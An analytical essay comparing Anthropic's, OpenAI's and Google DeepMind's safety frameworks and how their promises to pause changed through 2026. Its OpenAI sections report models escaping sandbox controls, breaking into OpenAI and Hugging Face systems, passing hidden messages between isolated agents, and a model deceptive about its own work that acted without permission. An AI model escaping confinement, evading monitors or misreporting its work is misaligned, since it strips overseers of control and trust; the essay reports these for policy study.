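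Anthropic had written some of its plans for what came after ASL-3 by the time it reached that level. In the same version 2.1, it added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced state programmes develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and split its threshold for automated AI research into two. Anthropic said these changes clarified which capabilities would need more than ASL-3 protection. It had therefore done a good part of the work it promised in 2023, but had removed the rule that would have stopped its training if that work wasn't done.

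Version 2.2 of the policy took effect even closer to the deadline, on 14 May 2025, eight days before the launch. Previously, the only insiders that ASL-3 security did not have to withstand were highly sophisticated ones under a state's control. The amendment extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and to any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat it had in mind came from many people getting an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen because somebody found a general way round the safeguards than because one of the few employees capable of stealing the weights did so.

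The argument is plausible for that threat. But under version 1.0's procedure, whether a model could keep training depended on how strict the security standard was, and Anthropic eased the standard just before it had to meet it. Anthropic may well have been able to meet the old standard, or to defend the new one to any panel of experts. Outsiders can't tell, which is the weakness of a promise to pause until safeguards are ready when the company making it also decides what counts as ready.

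The same events can be read more favourably, because a promise to pause can work by getting safeguards built in time, without a pause ever happening. Anthropic had said in 2023 that it would need strong protections before it deployed a model of this kind, and by May 2025 it had built many of them. It later listed classifiers that screen conversations for dangerous content, controls on who could get exemptions, bug bounties and numerous security measures. This was step 1 of the old procedure, since the safeguards were ready when the warning came and nothing had to stop. Anthropic now counts the pressure to build them in time as one of the policy's successes.

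On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that its new model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower of the two thresholds for automated AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had committed to do for new models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic replaced the policy two weeks later.

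### The end of the unilateral promise

Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic called the policy a "voluntary framework" when it announced this version, whereas it had used the phrase "a public commitment" in the opening of version 1.0. Anthropic no longer promised to stop whenever its safeguards fell behind its models, regardless of what its competitors were doing. It still promised to delay, but only in certain situations that depended on its competitors, such as when it had a clear lead over them.

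Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem. According to version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one company paused to improve its safeguards while others kept training models without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and to benefit the public. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

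Anthropic therefore separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." For models that dramatically accelerate AI research, for example, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that not even a team backed by a leading state could steal the weights and use them to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan for such models is to complete ambitious security research projects and to log and analyse all critical AI development inside the company, among other similar steps. A developer could do all of this and still be unable to make the argument Anthropic recommends.

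The plans are firmer for less advanced dangers. Anthropic says unconditionally that it "will maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections on models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It also makes quite definite promises to publish risk reports. But it removed the requirement to pause if safeguards are missing.

In the terms of the previous section, much of what Anthropic had promised became a statement of intention in 2026. In 2023, the phrase "not hard commitments" described Anthropic's internal forecasts. In 2026, Anthropic wrote "These are not hard commitments" about the goals in its new safety roadmap, which sets out the improvements it hopes to make in security and other safeguards. It calls them public goals, promises to report openly on its progress, and says it will try not to lower them merely because it can't reach them.

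Some readers evidently wondered whether Anthropic had ruled out pausing. In April it issued version 3.1, partly to make clear that "we remain free to take measures such as pausing" in any circumstances it thought appropriate. In version 3.4, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer, even where its competitor-related promises don't apply. Any company is free to pause its own work, so the first statement gives outsiders nothing to rely on. The second gives them very little, since Anthropic could strongly consider a pause without ever beginning one.

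The collective action argument describes a real problem, which METR had recognised when it first set out the idea of responsible scaling. But Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it instead rejected a very similar one. In a footnote to version 1.0, Anthropic explained that it would judge a model's risk against a baseline that excluded other companies' language models. It reasoned that including them might lead to a "race to the bottom", and that the catastrophic risk posed by other models did "not mean it is acceptable for ours to". By 2026, Anthropic was considering how much difference its own restraint would make, as well as the danger its models created.

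Every leading developer can argue that its rivals would carry on if it stopped, and if each accepts this as a reason not to commit, none will commit. Anthropic responds that governments or independent bodies should make all developers follow the rules, and says it will campaign for this. That may be the best solution, but it would remove one of the original attractions of these policies, which was that a company could adopt one without waiting for others.

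A second weakness is the claim that a developer which falls behind loses its influence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has long argued that the company improves the industry by example, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". In a footnote to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote that this still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) responded in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's strategy encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that the trade is a poor one because Anthropic's standard of safety is "still woefully inadequate". If a company in second place can still set a good example, it has less to fear from a pause than version 3 implies.

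The rewrite still has some merit. Sceptics had complained that Anthropic would never really stop alone, and that it let people believe it would. If Anthropic's leaders had come to agree that they wouldn't stop alone, keeping the old sentence would have been a kind of deception, and to be honest they had to either mean it or remove it. They removed it, which makes the policy weaker but the public better informed. The removal also suggests that the sceptics were broadly right about how Anthropic would act under pressure, although they were partly wrong about what the text required.

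### The delay of November 2026

Anthropic paused nine months after giving up the promise. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company was delaying the first stage of training its next model from November to January. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the delay of at least six weeks was meant to give Anthropic time to strengthen its security and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said no particular incident or concern had prompted it.

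He also disclosed two other delays, which some reports ran together with the first. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because the classifiers it uses to catch misuse were not good enough for models this capable. He said it had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and improved its monitoring. These delays are close to what version 1.0 would have required, since Anthropic held back training to improve security and deployment because its protections against misuse were not ready.

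Amodei presented Anthropic's steps as "voluntary and unilateral actions", which is a fair description under version 3.4 of its policy. The company had even reached a threshold that might once have obliged it to stop. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told American financial regulators on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI-driven research, which concerns a doubling of the pace at which AI improves. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had written that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

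In 2023, Anthropic included a capability of this sort in its sketch of ASL-4 and wrote that finding ASL-4 warning signs without the matching safeguards "would necessitate pausing training". Only test results could trigger that pause, so a forecast about future models would not have been enough. Under version 3.4, even a test result would not be enough. Crossing the threshold brings in stricter reporting and the security projects, but any duty to delay depends on what competitors are doing.

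The delay strongly suggests that Anthropic is willing to pause, but it is no evidence that the company had bound itself to do so. It is hard to say how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Amodei called six weeks "substantial", since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem alarmed: Anthropic had gone public eleven days earlier, and its shares closed almost 16 percent higher on the day of the announcement. One day's trading doesn't measure the harm of falling behind, but it is slight evidence against the fear that investors will always punish a company for holding back.

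Critics remained unconvinced. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had publicly declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. She also pointed out that Amodei had asked other developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one, while Anthropic would try waiting only 14 days. Mowshowitz accepted that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but said that it does not always do so.

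Amodei still thought that stopping or pausing AI development in general was "both infeasible and undesirable", but he said that if Anthropic ever came to believe it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". He also said the November delay would continue if the company was "not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Under version 1.0, Anthropic could have resumed training a model close to the danger point only after it had put a published set of containment measures in place, whereas in January 2027 it can resume once it is satisfied with its own progress.

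## What did OpenAI's post-mitigation rules forbid?

In December 2023, OpenAI wrote that a model "can be deployed" only if its post-mitigation score is no higher than "medium", and "can be developed further" only if that score is no higher than "high". OpenAI's own staff gave the model this score after adding safeguards, whereas Anthropic's duty to pause depended on whether its safeguards were ready. Read alone, OpenAI's two rules are firmer than Anthropic's central promise, which contains an awkward "and/or". But OpenAI softened them in several places later in the same document, and dropped both after sixteen months.

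### Two scores for one model

OpenAI's testers were to score a model twice in each of the four risk categories. For the pre-mitigation score, they would test it without safeguards, using their best prompts and versions of the model fine-tuned for the misuse in question, to find what OpenAI called the "worst known case". For the post-mitigation score, they would repeat the tests with the safeguards in place, again looking for the worst case.

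The pre-mitigation score determined how well OpenAI had to guard the weights, and the post-mitigation score determined what it could do with the model. Each score was the model's highest in any of the four categories, so a model that scored low on three and high on the fourth counted as high.

| Score after safeguards | Could OpenAI deploy the model? | Could OpenAI develop it further? |
|---|---|---|
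| Low or medium | Yes | Yes |
| High | No | Yes |
| Critical | No | No, except to make it safer |

OpenAI also promised to harden its security by the time any model reached a pre-mitigation score of "high", but it did not commit to stopping training if it missed that deadline. Anthropic had to halt training if its security measures were not ready in time.

OpenAI's rules were stricter than Anthropic's in how they treated forecasts. Anthropic's forecasts could not trigger a pause, but OpenAI applied both of its rules to models it had "forecasted to reach" a dangerous level. In one of its two worked scenarios, staff find a better way to prompt a model still in training and project that it will reach the critical risk level in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI then stops training the model until it has safeguards that would keep the risk at the high level. The rule is a little looser than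 the scenario, because it requires the safeguards only "by the time we reach that risk level".

### A very persuasive model

OpenAI's other scenario concerns persuasion. OpenAI rated a model medium if it was about as persuasive as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper or a conversation with a random stranger. A model rated high would match "a country-wide change agent" and could sway elections. One rated critical could get almost anyone to act against their own interests.

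In the scenario, OpenAI has just finished training a model, and the Preparedness team raises the model's pre-mitigation score for persuasion to high in its monthly report. The chair of the Safety Advisory Group, a panel drawn from across the company, accepts the evidence. OpenAI then may not release the model without safeguards, and it has to protect the weights from likely thieves, which here would include foreign disinformation groups. The team works out safeguards, the advisory group and the company's leadership approve them, and the board doesn't object. Further tests still rate the model high without the safeguards but medium with them. An outside auditor confirms this, "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found", and OpenAI releases the model.

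So a high pre-mitigation score only delayed a release until the safeguards worked, and OpenAI could keep developing the model in the meantime.

The scenario leaves out how anyone would know that the safeguards had worked. In one candidate test on OpenAI's mock scorecard, testers compare how many people change their minds on a political issue after reading the model's articles and after reading human-written ones. Suppose that the human articles persuade 10 percent of readers and the unprotected model's articles persuade 30 percent. OpenAI then trains the model to refuse political work, but testers who try to get around the refusals obtain articles that persuade 14 percent. The mock scorecard gives no pass marks, so OpenAI would have had to decide whether that result counted as medium risk, quite possibly after seeing it.

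### The looser passages

The most important qualification to the deployment rule is a bracketed note that "restricting deployment to trusted parties" could be an effective mitigation. This is sensible policy, because a model that is dangerous in the hands of the public may be fairly safe in the hands of vetted laboratories. But it fits badly with the scoring system, because scores are based on tests of the model, and the results don't depend on who the customers are. To lower a score from high to medium by vetting customers, OpenAI would have to add a judgement about who was likely to misuse the model, and it gave no method for making one. In practice, the rule prevented OpenAI from releasing a model rated high to everybody, but not necessarily from selling it to customers it trusted.

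OpenAI also wrote that it would hold back a model rated "high" risk until there were "reasonably mitigations in place". The wording looks like a typo, and it is unclear whether the mitigations had to be reasonable or only more or less in place.

OpenAI wrote that it was "aiming to keep" risk at medium or below, which weakens its rules less than it seems to. A company can aim to keep all its models' scores at medium or below and still have a rule about releasing one that scores high. But OpenAI listed the aim among its "baseline commitments", which is some reason to think it had committed only to an aim.

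The development rule has more serious exceptions. OpenAI wrote that the ban on developing critical models "should not preclude safety-enhancing development". Some such exception is necessary, or the company could never make a critical model safe. But work on safety often makes a model more capable too. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell. OpenAI didn't say how it would classify such work.

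OpenAI then added that it would continue with other development only "if we can reasonably assure ourselves" that this was safe. This could be a further condition, so that OpenAI must both get the score down to high and satisfy itself that continuing is safe. It could also be an alternative, so that OpenAI may continue developing a model still at critical as long as it feels reasonably assured. The word "only" favours the stricter reading. But the sentence directly follows the exception for safety work, in an account of what OpenAI would do while it had a critical model, which favours the looser reading. A company that wanted to continue could adopt the looser reading without obvious bad faith.

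One passage makes the development rule stricter for critical risks. OpenAI said it would need "dependable evidence" that the model would not start on critical tasks unless explicitly told to. It didn't say what evidence would be dependable, but the requirement anticipated much of what went wrong in 2026.

OpenAI asked the advisory group to recommend measures that were as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" without compromising safety, and called pausing a potentially necessary "last resort". This doesn't contradict either rule, because the company must still pause if nothing else brings the score down. The instruction probably matters more earlier, when the same group decides whether the safeguards are good enough, because a panel told to avoid disruption will be inclined to find that they are.

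### Did "deployment" include OpenAI's own staff?

OpenAI's rules probably allowed the company to finish a model that scored high and let its own employees use it for their daily work, as long as it kept the model from the public. In a footnote, OpenAI defined deployment as the range of ways of releasing a technology "for external impact". Anthropic's rule, by contrast, counted use by its own staff as deployment.

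The explicit definition outweighs two pieces of evidence on the other side. OpenAI's section on security mentions "deploying only into restricted environments", which could describe use inside the company. A determined reader could also argue that a model writing OpenAI's code has an external impact through the products it helps to build.

The gap matters most for model autonomy. OpenAI rated a model high in this category if it could do open-ended machine-learning work on a real codebase, and that work would be a significant step towards self-improving AI. Such a model would be most obviously useful inside an AI company. OpenAI's deployment rule would have kept it from customers, most of whom don't train frontier models, but left OpenAI free to use it to build its next model. The development rule would have applied only once a model was rated critical, when it might be able to do AI research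 without human help.

### Too high, too vague, or unusually concrete?

Early readers complained about the thresholds. Mowshowitz wrote in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that the Critical thresholds and the High threshold for autonomy seemed too high. Stein-Perlman wrote in *OpenAI preparedness framework* that he really hoped OpenAI would lower them in the finished version.

The definitions give them a good case. A model could reach critical in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects" without human help. Read literally, this excludes a model that could do so in nine tenths of the world's software, though it might still qualify under an alternative test, by devising and carrying out novel attacks on well-defended targets from a general instruction. In biology, a model that enabled anyone with an introductory university course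 to create a known threat was rated only high, so OpenAI could keep making it more capable.

The height of the thresholds may have mattered more than any of the qualifications. When OpenAI replaced the original framework with its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. If so, the deployment rule probably never stopped a release in the sixteen months it was in force, and its qualifications were never tested.

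A more practical complaint was that OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 without publishing a scorecard. OpenAI said at the time that the model scored no higher than medium in any category, as the rule required. It published the scores later in the model's system card, a report on its testing. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* dates the card to August 2024. The card rated GPT-4o medium for persuasion and low for the other three categories.

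If those scores were right, OpenAI had kept to its deployment rule. The delay in publishing the scorecard broke a separate promise only if OpenAI had committed to publishing it. OpenAI had described the scorecard as a section of its "living document", in which "we will indicate our current assessments". Since the document was public, readers could fairly expect the assessments to be public too. But OpenAI explicitly promised only that its reports and decisions would be visible to the board and within the company, and it set no date for showing them to anyone else. The delay was therefore disappointing but not a clear breach. Still, for about three months the public had to take OpenAI's word that it had followed its best-known safety rule.

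The same critics also liked much about the framework. Stein-Perlman approved of making deployment and development depend on test results "in a prespecified way". Mowshowitz found the framework very vague in places and thought it relied on OpenAI to honour its spirit, but wrote that it had exceeded his expectations. He said he was happy that "we can talk price", meaning that he and OpenAI could now argue about where to put the thresholds.

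OpenAI's 2023 rules named a risk level and attached a consequence to it, so a critic who thought the level too high could say exactly what to change. If OpenAI had publicly released a model that it had itself rated high after safeguards, anyone with the scorecard could easily have shown the breach. The rules seem weaker on the rating itself, because they gave OpenAI very few instructions for deciding it.

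### "Currently"

OpenAI restated both rules in an update before an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025. The wording is almost the same as in 2023, except that OpenAI added "Currently" before the rule on deployment. A few lines earlier, OpenAI announced that it was working on a revised framework for later that year.

The word "currently" makes the sentence less like a promise and more like a description of present policy, so others have weaker grounds for complaint if OpenAI acts differently later. It also gave readers fair warning that the rules could change, and OpenAI replaced them about two months later.

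### Version 2

The second version, dated 15 April 2025, has no post-mitigation score. OpenAI removed the levels "low" and "medium", saying they "were not operationally involved" in its preparedness work. This is an odd description of "medium", which had been the highest post-mitigation score a model could have and still be released. Presumably OpenAI meant that no model had come near that limit, and that in practice its staff checked only whether a model was "high".

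"High" and "Critical" now describe what a model can do before anyone adds safeguards. OpenAI may deploy a model with High capability once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm from that capability. To show this, staff write a report that lists the ways the harm could occur, the safeguard against each, the evidence that it works and the risk that remains. The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

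This partly answers the objection that OpenAI had no method for judging mitigations. Vetting customers also makes more sense here, because the group assesses the risk of a particular release and no longer needs a test score to fall. But OpenAI gave up the fixed level that the remaining risk had to fall to. Stein-Perlman argued in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, published the same day, that the new text "isn't much of a commitment", because it specified so little about the level of assurance.

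Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) made a still stronger claim in the title of their paper, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. OpenAI does require "robust and effective safeguards" on High models, but it also warned readers not to treat its examples of safeguards as a definitive checklist, so the text doesn't oblige it to use any particular one. The public may not have lost much in April 2025, because the old limit of "medium" had no numerical threshold. OpenAI had almost as much discretion in deciding what counted as medium as it now has in deciding what is sufficient.

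The new text is in one way much firmer on development. If a model reaches Critical capability, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The text makes no exception for safety work and doesn't mention reasonable assurance. But the halt is rather easy to end, because OpenAI only has to specify these measures. After that, the more general requirement is that safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk during development. OpenAI said only that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached this level, whereas Anthropic had once promised to define ASL-4 before it was needed.

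OpenAI also moved the thresholds, lowering some and raising others. In cybersecurity, "all software projects" became "many hardened real-world critical systems", a threshold a model could reach much sooner. In biology, a model that lets anyone create a known threat no longer counts as Critical for that reason alone. In AI research, the old example of a critical ability was finding and confirming a twofold gain in computing efficiency without help. The new threshold is either a superhuman research agent or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

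OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework because it did not fit the new criteria for severe harm. The model in OpenAI's scenario, which could have swayed a national election, would no longer trigger any of the framework's requirements. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its usage policies and investigations of misuse.

Version 2 also closed part of the gap over internal use. It covers "significant agents deployed only internally" if they are a substantial advance in capability. Before using a model with High cyber capability internally on a large scale, OpenAI must also protect against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. For a model with High ability in AI research, however, the table of responses requires only better security, so OpenAI could still use such a model to develop its successor.

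### A model that OpenAI never released

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Within weeks, a model that OpenAI did not plan to release caused a kind of problem that a rule about releases can't prevent.

In July, during an internal test of hacking ability, a research model about as large as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol bypassed the controls meant to keep it off the internet. It broke into part of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, the model wrote files to an internal software store to pass messages between agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules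 after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had not been monitoring the model, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

Neither version of the framework would clearly have stopped this. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity, and both versions let the company keep developing a High model. A test inside a research cluster is not a deployment under the 2023 version, and it is not clearly a "large-scale internal deployment" under the 2025 version.

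### Astra and the duty to halt

The halt rule had its first real test the next month. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. OpenAI used the version 2 definition, which refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". It might have found Critical capability easier to rule out under the 2023 wording.

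According to the table in version 2, OpenAI should have halted Astra's development if Astra was Critical and OpenAI had not yet specified a Critical standard. OpenAI took the narrower step of tightening its security controls and pausing "internal activities involving Astra that do not yet meet" them, while other work on the model continued. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required, but the table uses the word "halt".

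OpenAI could defend itself in two ways. It could argue that it had not found Astra to be Critical, but had only failed to rule this out. That is a fair reading of the table, though elsewhere in version 2 OpenAI required extra safeguards for models that it merely forecast would reach the level. It could also argue that the new controls were the Critical standard, so the duty to halt ended almost as soon as it began. OpenAI described isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger protection of the weights and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent, but did not call these controls a Critical standard. An outsider can't show that OpenAI broke the rule, but it is also hard to argue that the rule, rather than OpenAI's judgement that week, determined what happened.

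Even so, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for good results) on the company's latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold, as were many of the jobs involving Astra. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the new, more secure systems first, much as the 2023 exception would have suggested. It also now required monitoring whenever models at least as capable as Sol used tools in training or testing. This monitoring took roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

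OpenAI also announced that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring these safeguards together. In 2025 the company had expected to update the framework before a model reached Critical, but this announcement came after one had possibly done so. By then, the *Financial Times* had also reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*), although OpenAI disputed this and said that the team remained.

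### The September pause

On 20 September, an agent in a training run found a gap in the system meant to confine it to a stored copy of the web and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitors caught this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the run, according to 日本時事新聞. A month earlier, OpenAI had written that it expected its teams to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. Unless this alert had a lower priority, staff missed that target by a wide margin.

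OpenAI then extended the stop from the one run to all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked its own defences again to look for others. The pause lasted until 1 October. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe.

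This was the broadest pause OpenAI had announced, and neither of the original rules would have required it. Both depended on how dangerous a model's abilities were, and nobody had raised a model's score in September. OpenAI paused because one of the assumptions behind its safety argument had proved false. The incident suggests that the framework covered too few sources of danger, and that OpenAI was willing to pause, at least for eleven days, when no rule required it.

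OpenAI made a similar decision the same month, when it scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The company said the model fell short on safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it continued with tasks without asking for permission (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). Neither fault is a tracked category in either version of the framework. The closest requirement in the 2023 text is for "dependable evidence" of alignment, which applied only to critical risks.

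### What stands in their place

OpenAI has since described a broader set of controls. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and said it was working on a framework to codify the practice. In October, it announced that it would no longer let frontier models reach the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

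OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, divides a model's lifecycle into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient, according to 日本時事新聞. The company has also built a central control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The control is a useful addition to any promise to pause, because in September OpenAI needed hours to stop a single run.

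The two rules of 2023 have therefore given way to the following.

| Step | Rule of December 2023 | Rule at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Release to the public | Only at "medium" or below after safeguards | A High model only once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and after a safety review |
| Use by OpenAI's staff | No clear limit | Only after a safety review, with tests of alignment and of how easily people can monitor the model |
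| Further development | Only at "high" or below after safeguards | At Critical, only with sufficient safeguards, and not until OpenAI has specified the standard they must meet |

The entries about High and Critical models come from version 2, and the safety reviews come from the November document. The reviews cover more than the old rules did. OpenAI now treats the start of staff use as a major change in risk, because the model then gains access to the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI's 2023 definition of deployment excluded that step.

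## Did Google DeepMind's 2024 framework commit it to anything?

Google DeepMind's 2024 framework gave critics less to examine than OpenAI's did. It described seven dangerous capabilities and two scales of safeguards, but it didn't say which safeguards any of the capabilities would require. Its only guidance on what the company would do about a dangerous model was a few sentences about how it would respond to a test result.

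### A promise to write a plan

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* says the company "will formulate a response plan" when a model passes the early warning evaluations. This is firmer than the language about running the evaluations on schedule, which the company was only "aiming to" do. But it commits the company to writing a plan without limiting what the plan may contain. If a model passed the test for helping amateurs develop known biological threats, Google DeepMind could plan to delay the release for a year or to add a filter, and either plan would meet the commitment.

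Another sentence, next to the list of capabilities, is slightly stronger. Google DeepMind wrote that it would "apply appropriate mitigations to models that reach evaluation thresholds", so it would be hard to defend doing nothing. But "appropriate" was vague, because the company had not yet decided which mitigations were appropriate for any of the seven capabilities.

The framework described the options for safeguards in some detail. Security ran from level 0, ordinary industry practice such as multi-factor authentication, to level 4, at which people would generally have no access to the model weights. Deployment safeguards ran from level 0, the usual safety training and filters, to level 3, which would give high confidence that nobody could reach the dangerous capability. Google DeepMind admitted that achieving level 3 was an open research problem. At deployment level 2, the company would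 set a target for how well its safeguards must withstand attack, and would release the model only after showing that they met it.

Google DeepMind left the matching of safeguards to capabilities for a later version of the framework. This is easy to miss because capabilities and safeguards both have numbered levels, but "Bio amateur enablement level 1" does not require level 1 safeguards, or any other particular level. If Google DeepMind had written that this capability required level 2 on both safeguard scales, it would have made a commitment that somebody could check.

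This omission fits badly with a principle on the document's first page, to "prepare and articulate mitigation plans in advance". Google DeepMind could reasonably reply that a plan written after an early warning still comes in advance, since a model should pass the tests well before it becomes dangerous. But the company would then be writing the plan for a particular model, quite possibly one with a launch date. METR's worry about developers changing their tests under pressure applies equally to writing plans under pressure. Dragan and colleagues added that the plan should consider "the overall balance of benefits and risks", so the more useful a model was, the easier it would be to justify light safeguards.

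Google DeepMind was only "piloting" this exploratory first version and aimed to have it in operation by early 2025. So on a strict reading, even the framework's firm verbs created no duty regarding any model that Google released in 2024.

### "Put on hold", or something else

The framework's firmest sentence covers a model that reaches the test thresholds before the safeguards are ready. In that case, Google DeepMind "would put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols". The stated purpose is to ensure that no model reaches a Critical Capability Level (CCL) without appropriate security, and that the company does not deploy a model at a CCL without appropriate deployment safeguards.

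The stated purpose limits how Google DeepMind can use the option of an additional protocol, although the "or" looks like an easy way out. The only example of such a protocol is a more precise set of early warning tests, so the company could apparently respond to a warning by adopting better tests.

Suppose again that a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, and that it passes the early warning tests at 90 units, before the security is ready. Google DeepMind may stop training there, or it may continue and run more precise tests at 200, 350 and 500 units while its engineers work on security. If they finish in time, the model can go past 600 units without a halt. If they haven't finished by 590, only a halt would serve the stated purpose, because another test wouldn't protect the weights. So the "or" lets the company delay a halt, and perhaps avoid one, but not train an inadequately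 protected model past the danger point.

Anthropic's first policy was stricter about the order of events, because it required a pause before any investigation, while Google DeepMind could investigate as training continued. Google DeepMind's procedure disrupts training less if the warning is false, but it is riskier if the estimate of 600 is wrong. The two companies were closer on where the limit lies than their reputations suggest. Both required security before a model reached the dangerous level and deployment safeguards before they released it.

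The word "would" weakens the sentence less than it might seem to, because it follows "If this happens" and refers to a situation that the company expected might occur. The sentence therefore reads more like a rule than speculation, and METR later read it as a commitment to halt. A more serious problem is that it applies only when safeguards "at appropriate levels" are not ready. If Google DeepMind decided that ordinary industry security was appropriate for a capability, the safeguards would always be ready and the duty to halt would never arise.

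### "No commitments"

Zach Stein-Perlman, who had also criticised OpenAI's framework, argued in May 2024 that Google DeepMind's contained no commitments. He pointed out that the company often used the word "aim" but never used "commit". His deeper objection was that the text was too imprecise to commit to. Google DeepMind could have promised to run its tests regularly, but not to follow its safeguards, because it hadn't said which results called for which safeguards.

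The details about testing seemed reasonable to him, and he thought it useful for companies to describe their plans. But he also wanted them to make hard commitments and to distinguish these clearly from their plans. He didn't think a company that offered only plans deserved much credit.

His first claim is slightly too strong, since Google DeepMind used "will" about its response plan and "would" about a halt. Still, the absence of "commit" is some evidence of the company's intent, because it used the word elsewhere. In announcing the framework, Dragan and colleagues wrote that Google's AI Principles, a much more general document, "commit us to pursuing widespread benefit while mitigating risks." They described the framework as one measure that would help Google meet those commitments.

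The second claim is harder to answer. Stein-Perlman thought that six of the seven capabilities would be a very big deal if a model had them, which might mean that the thresholds were too high. But he noted that nobody could really tell without knowing what safeguards came with them. A high threshold is tolerable if the company takes strong precautions before a model reaches it, and even lowering the threshold achieves little if the company does little when a model crosses it.

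Rohin Shah, a researcher who helped develop the framework, replied to him publicly. Shah clarified that "deployment" meant external deployment unless the text indicated otherwise, and that the phrase about three months of fine-tuning progress was a clumsy attempt to also cover models already in use. He also said that Google already did some of the security work that the document left out, such as running a programme against insider threats.

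Shah more or less agreed with the main criticism, that Google DeepMind had held back from making commitments, but he defended the choice. He said the science was at an early stage, so the company preferred to try the framework out and fix its problems before making commitments. It was already testing for dangerous capabilities and had published results for Gemini 1.5. He was glad that Google's leaders took commitments seriously enough to think hard about which ones they were willing to make.

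Shah's argument has considerable merit. Anthropic, for example, withdrew its promise to define ASL-4 less than eight weeks before the definition was due. A company that promises less will break or withdraw fewer promises, and its readers will know better which ones to believe. The argument also explains why the text's soft language might reflect honesty about unsettled science, and not simply a wish to keep options open.

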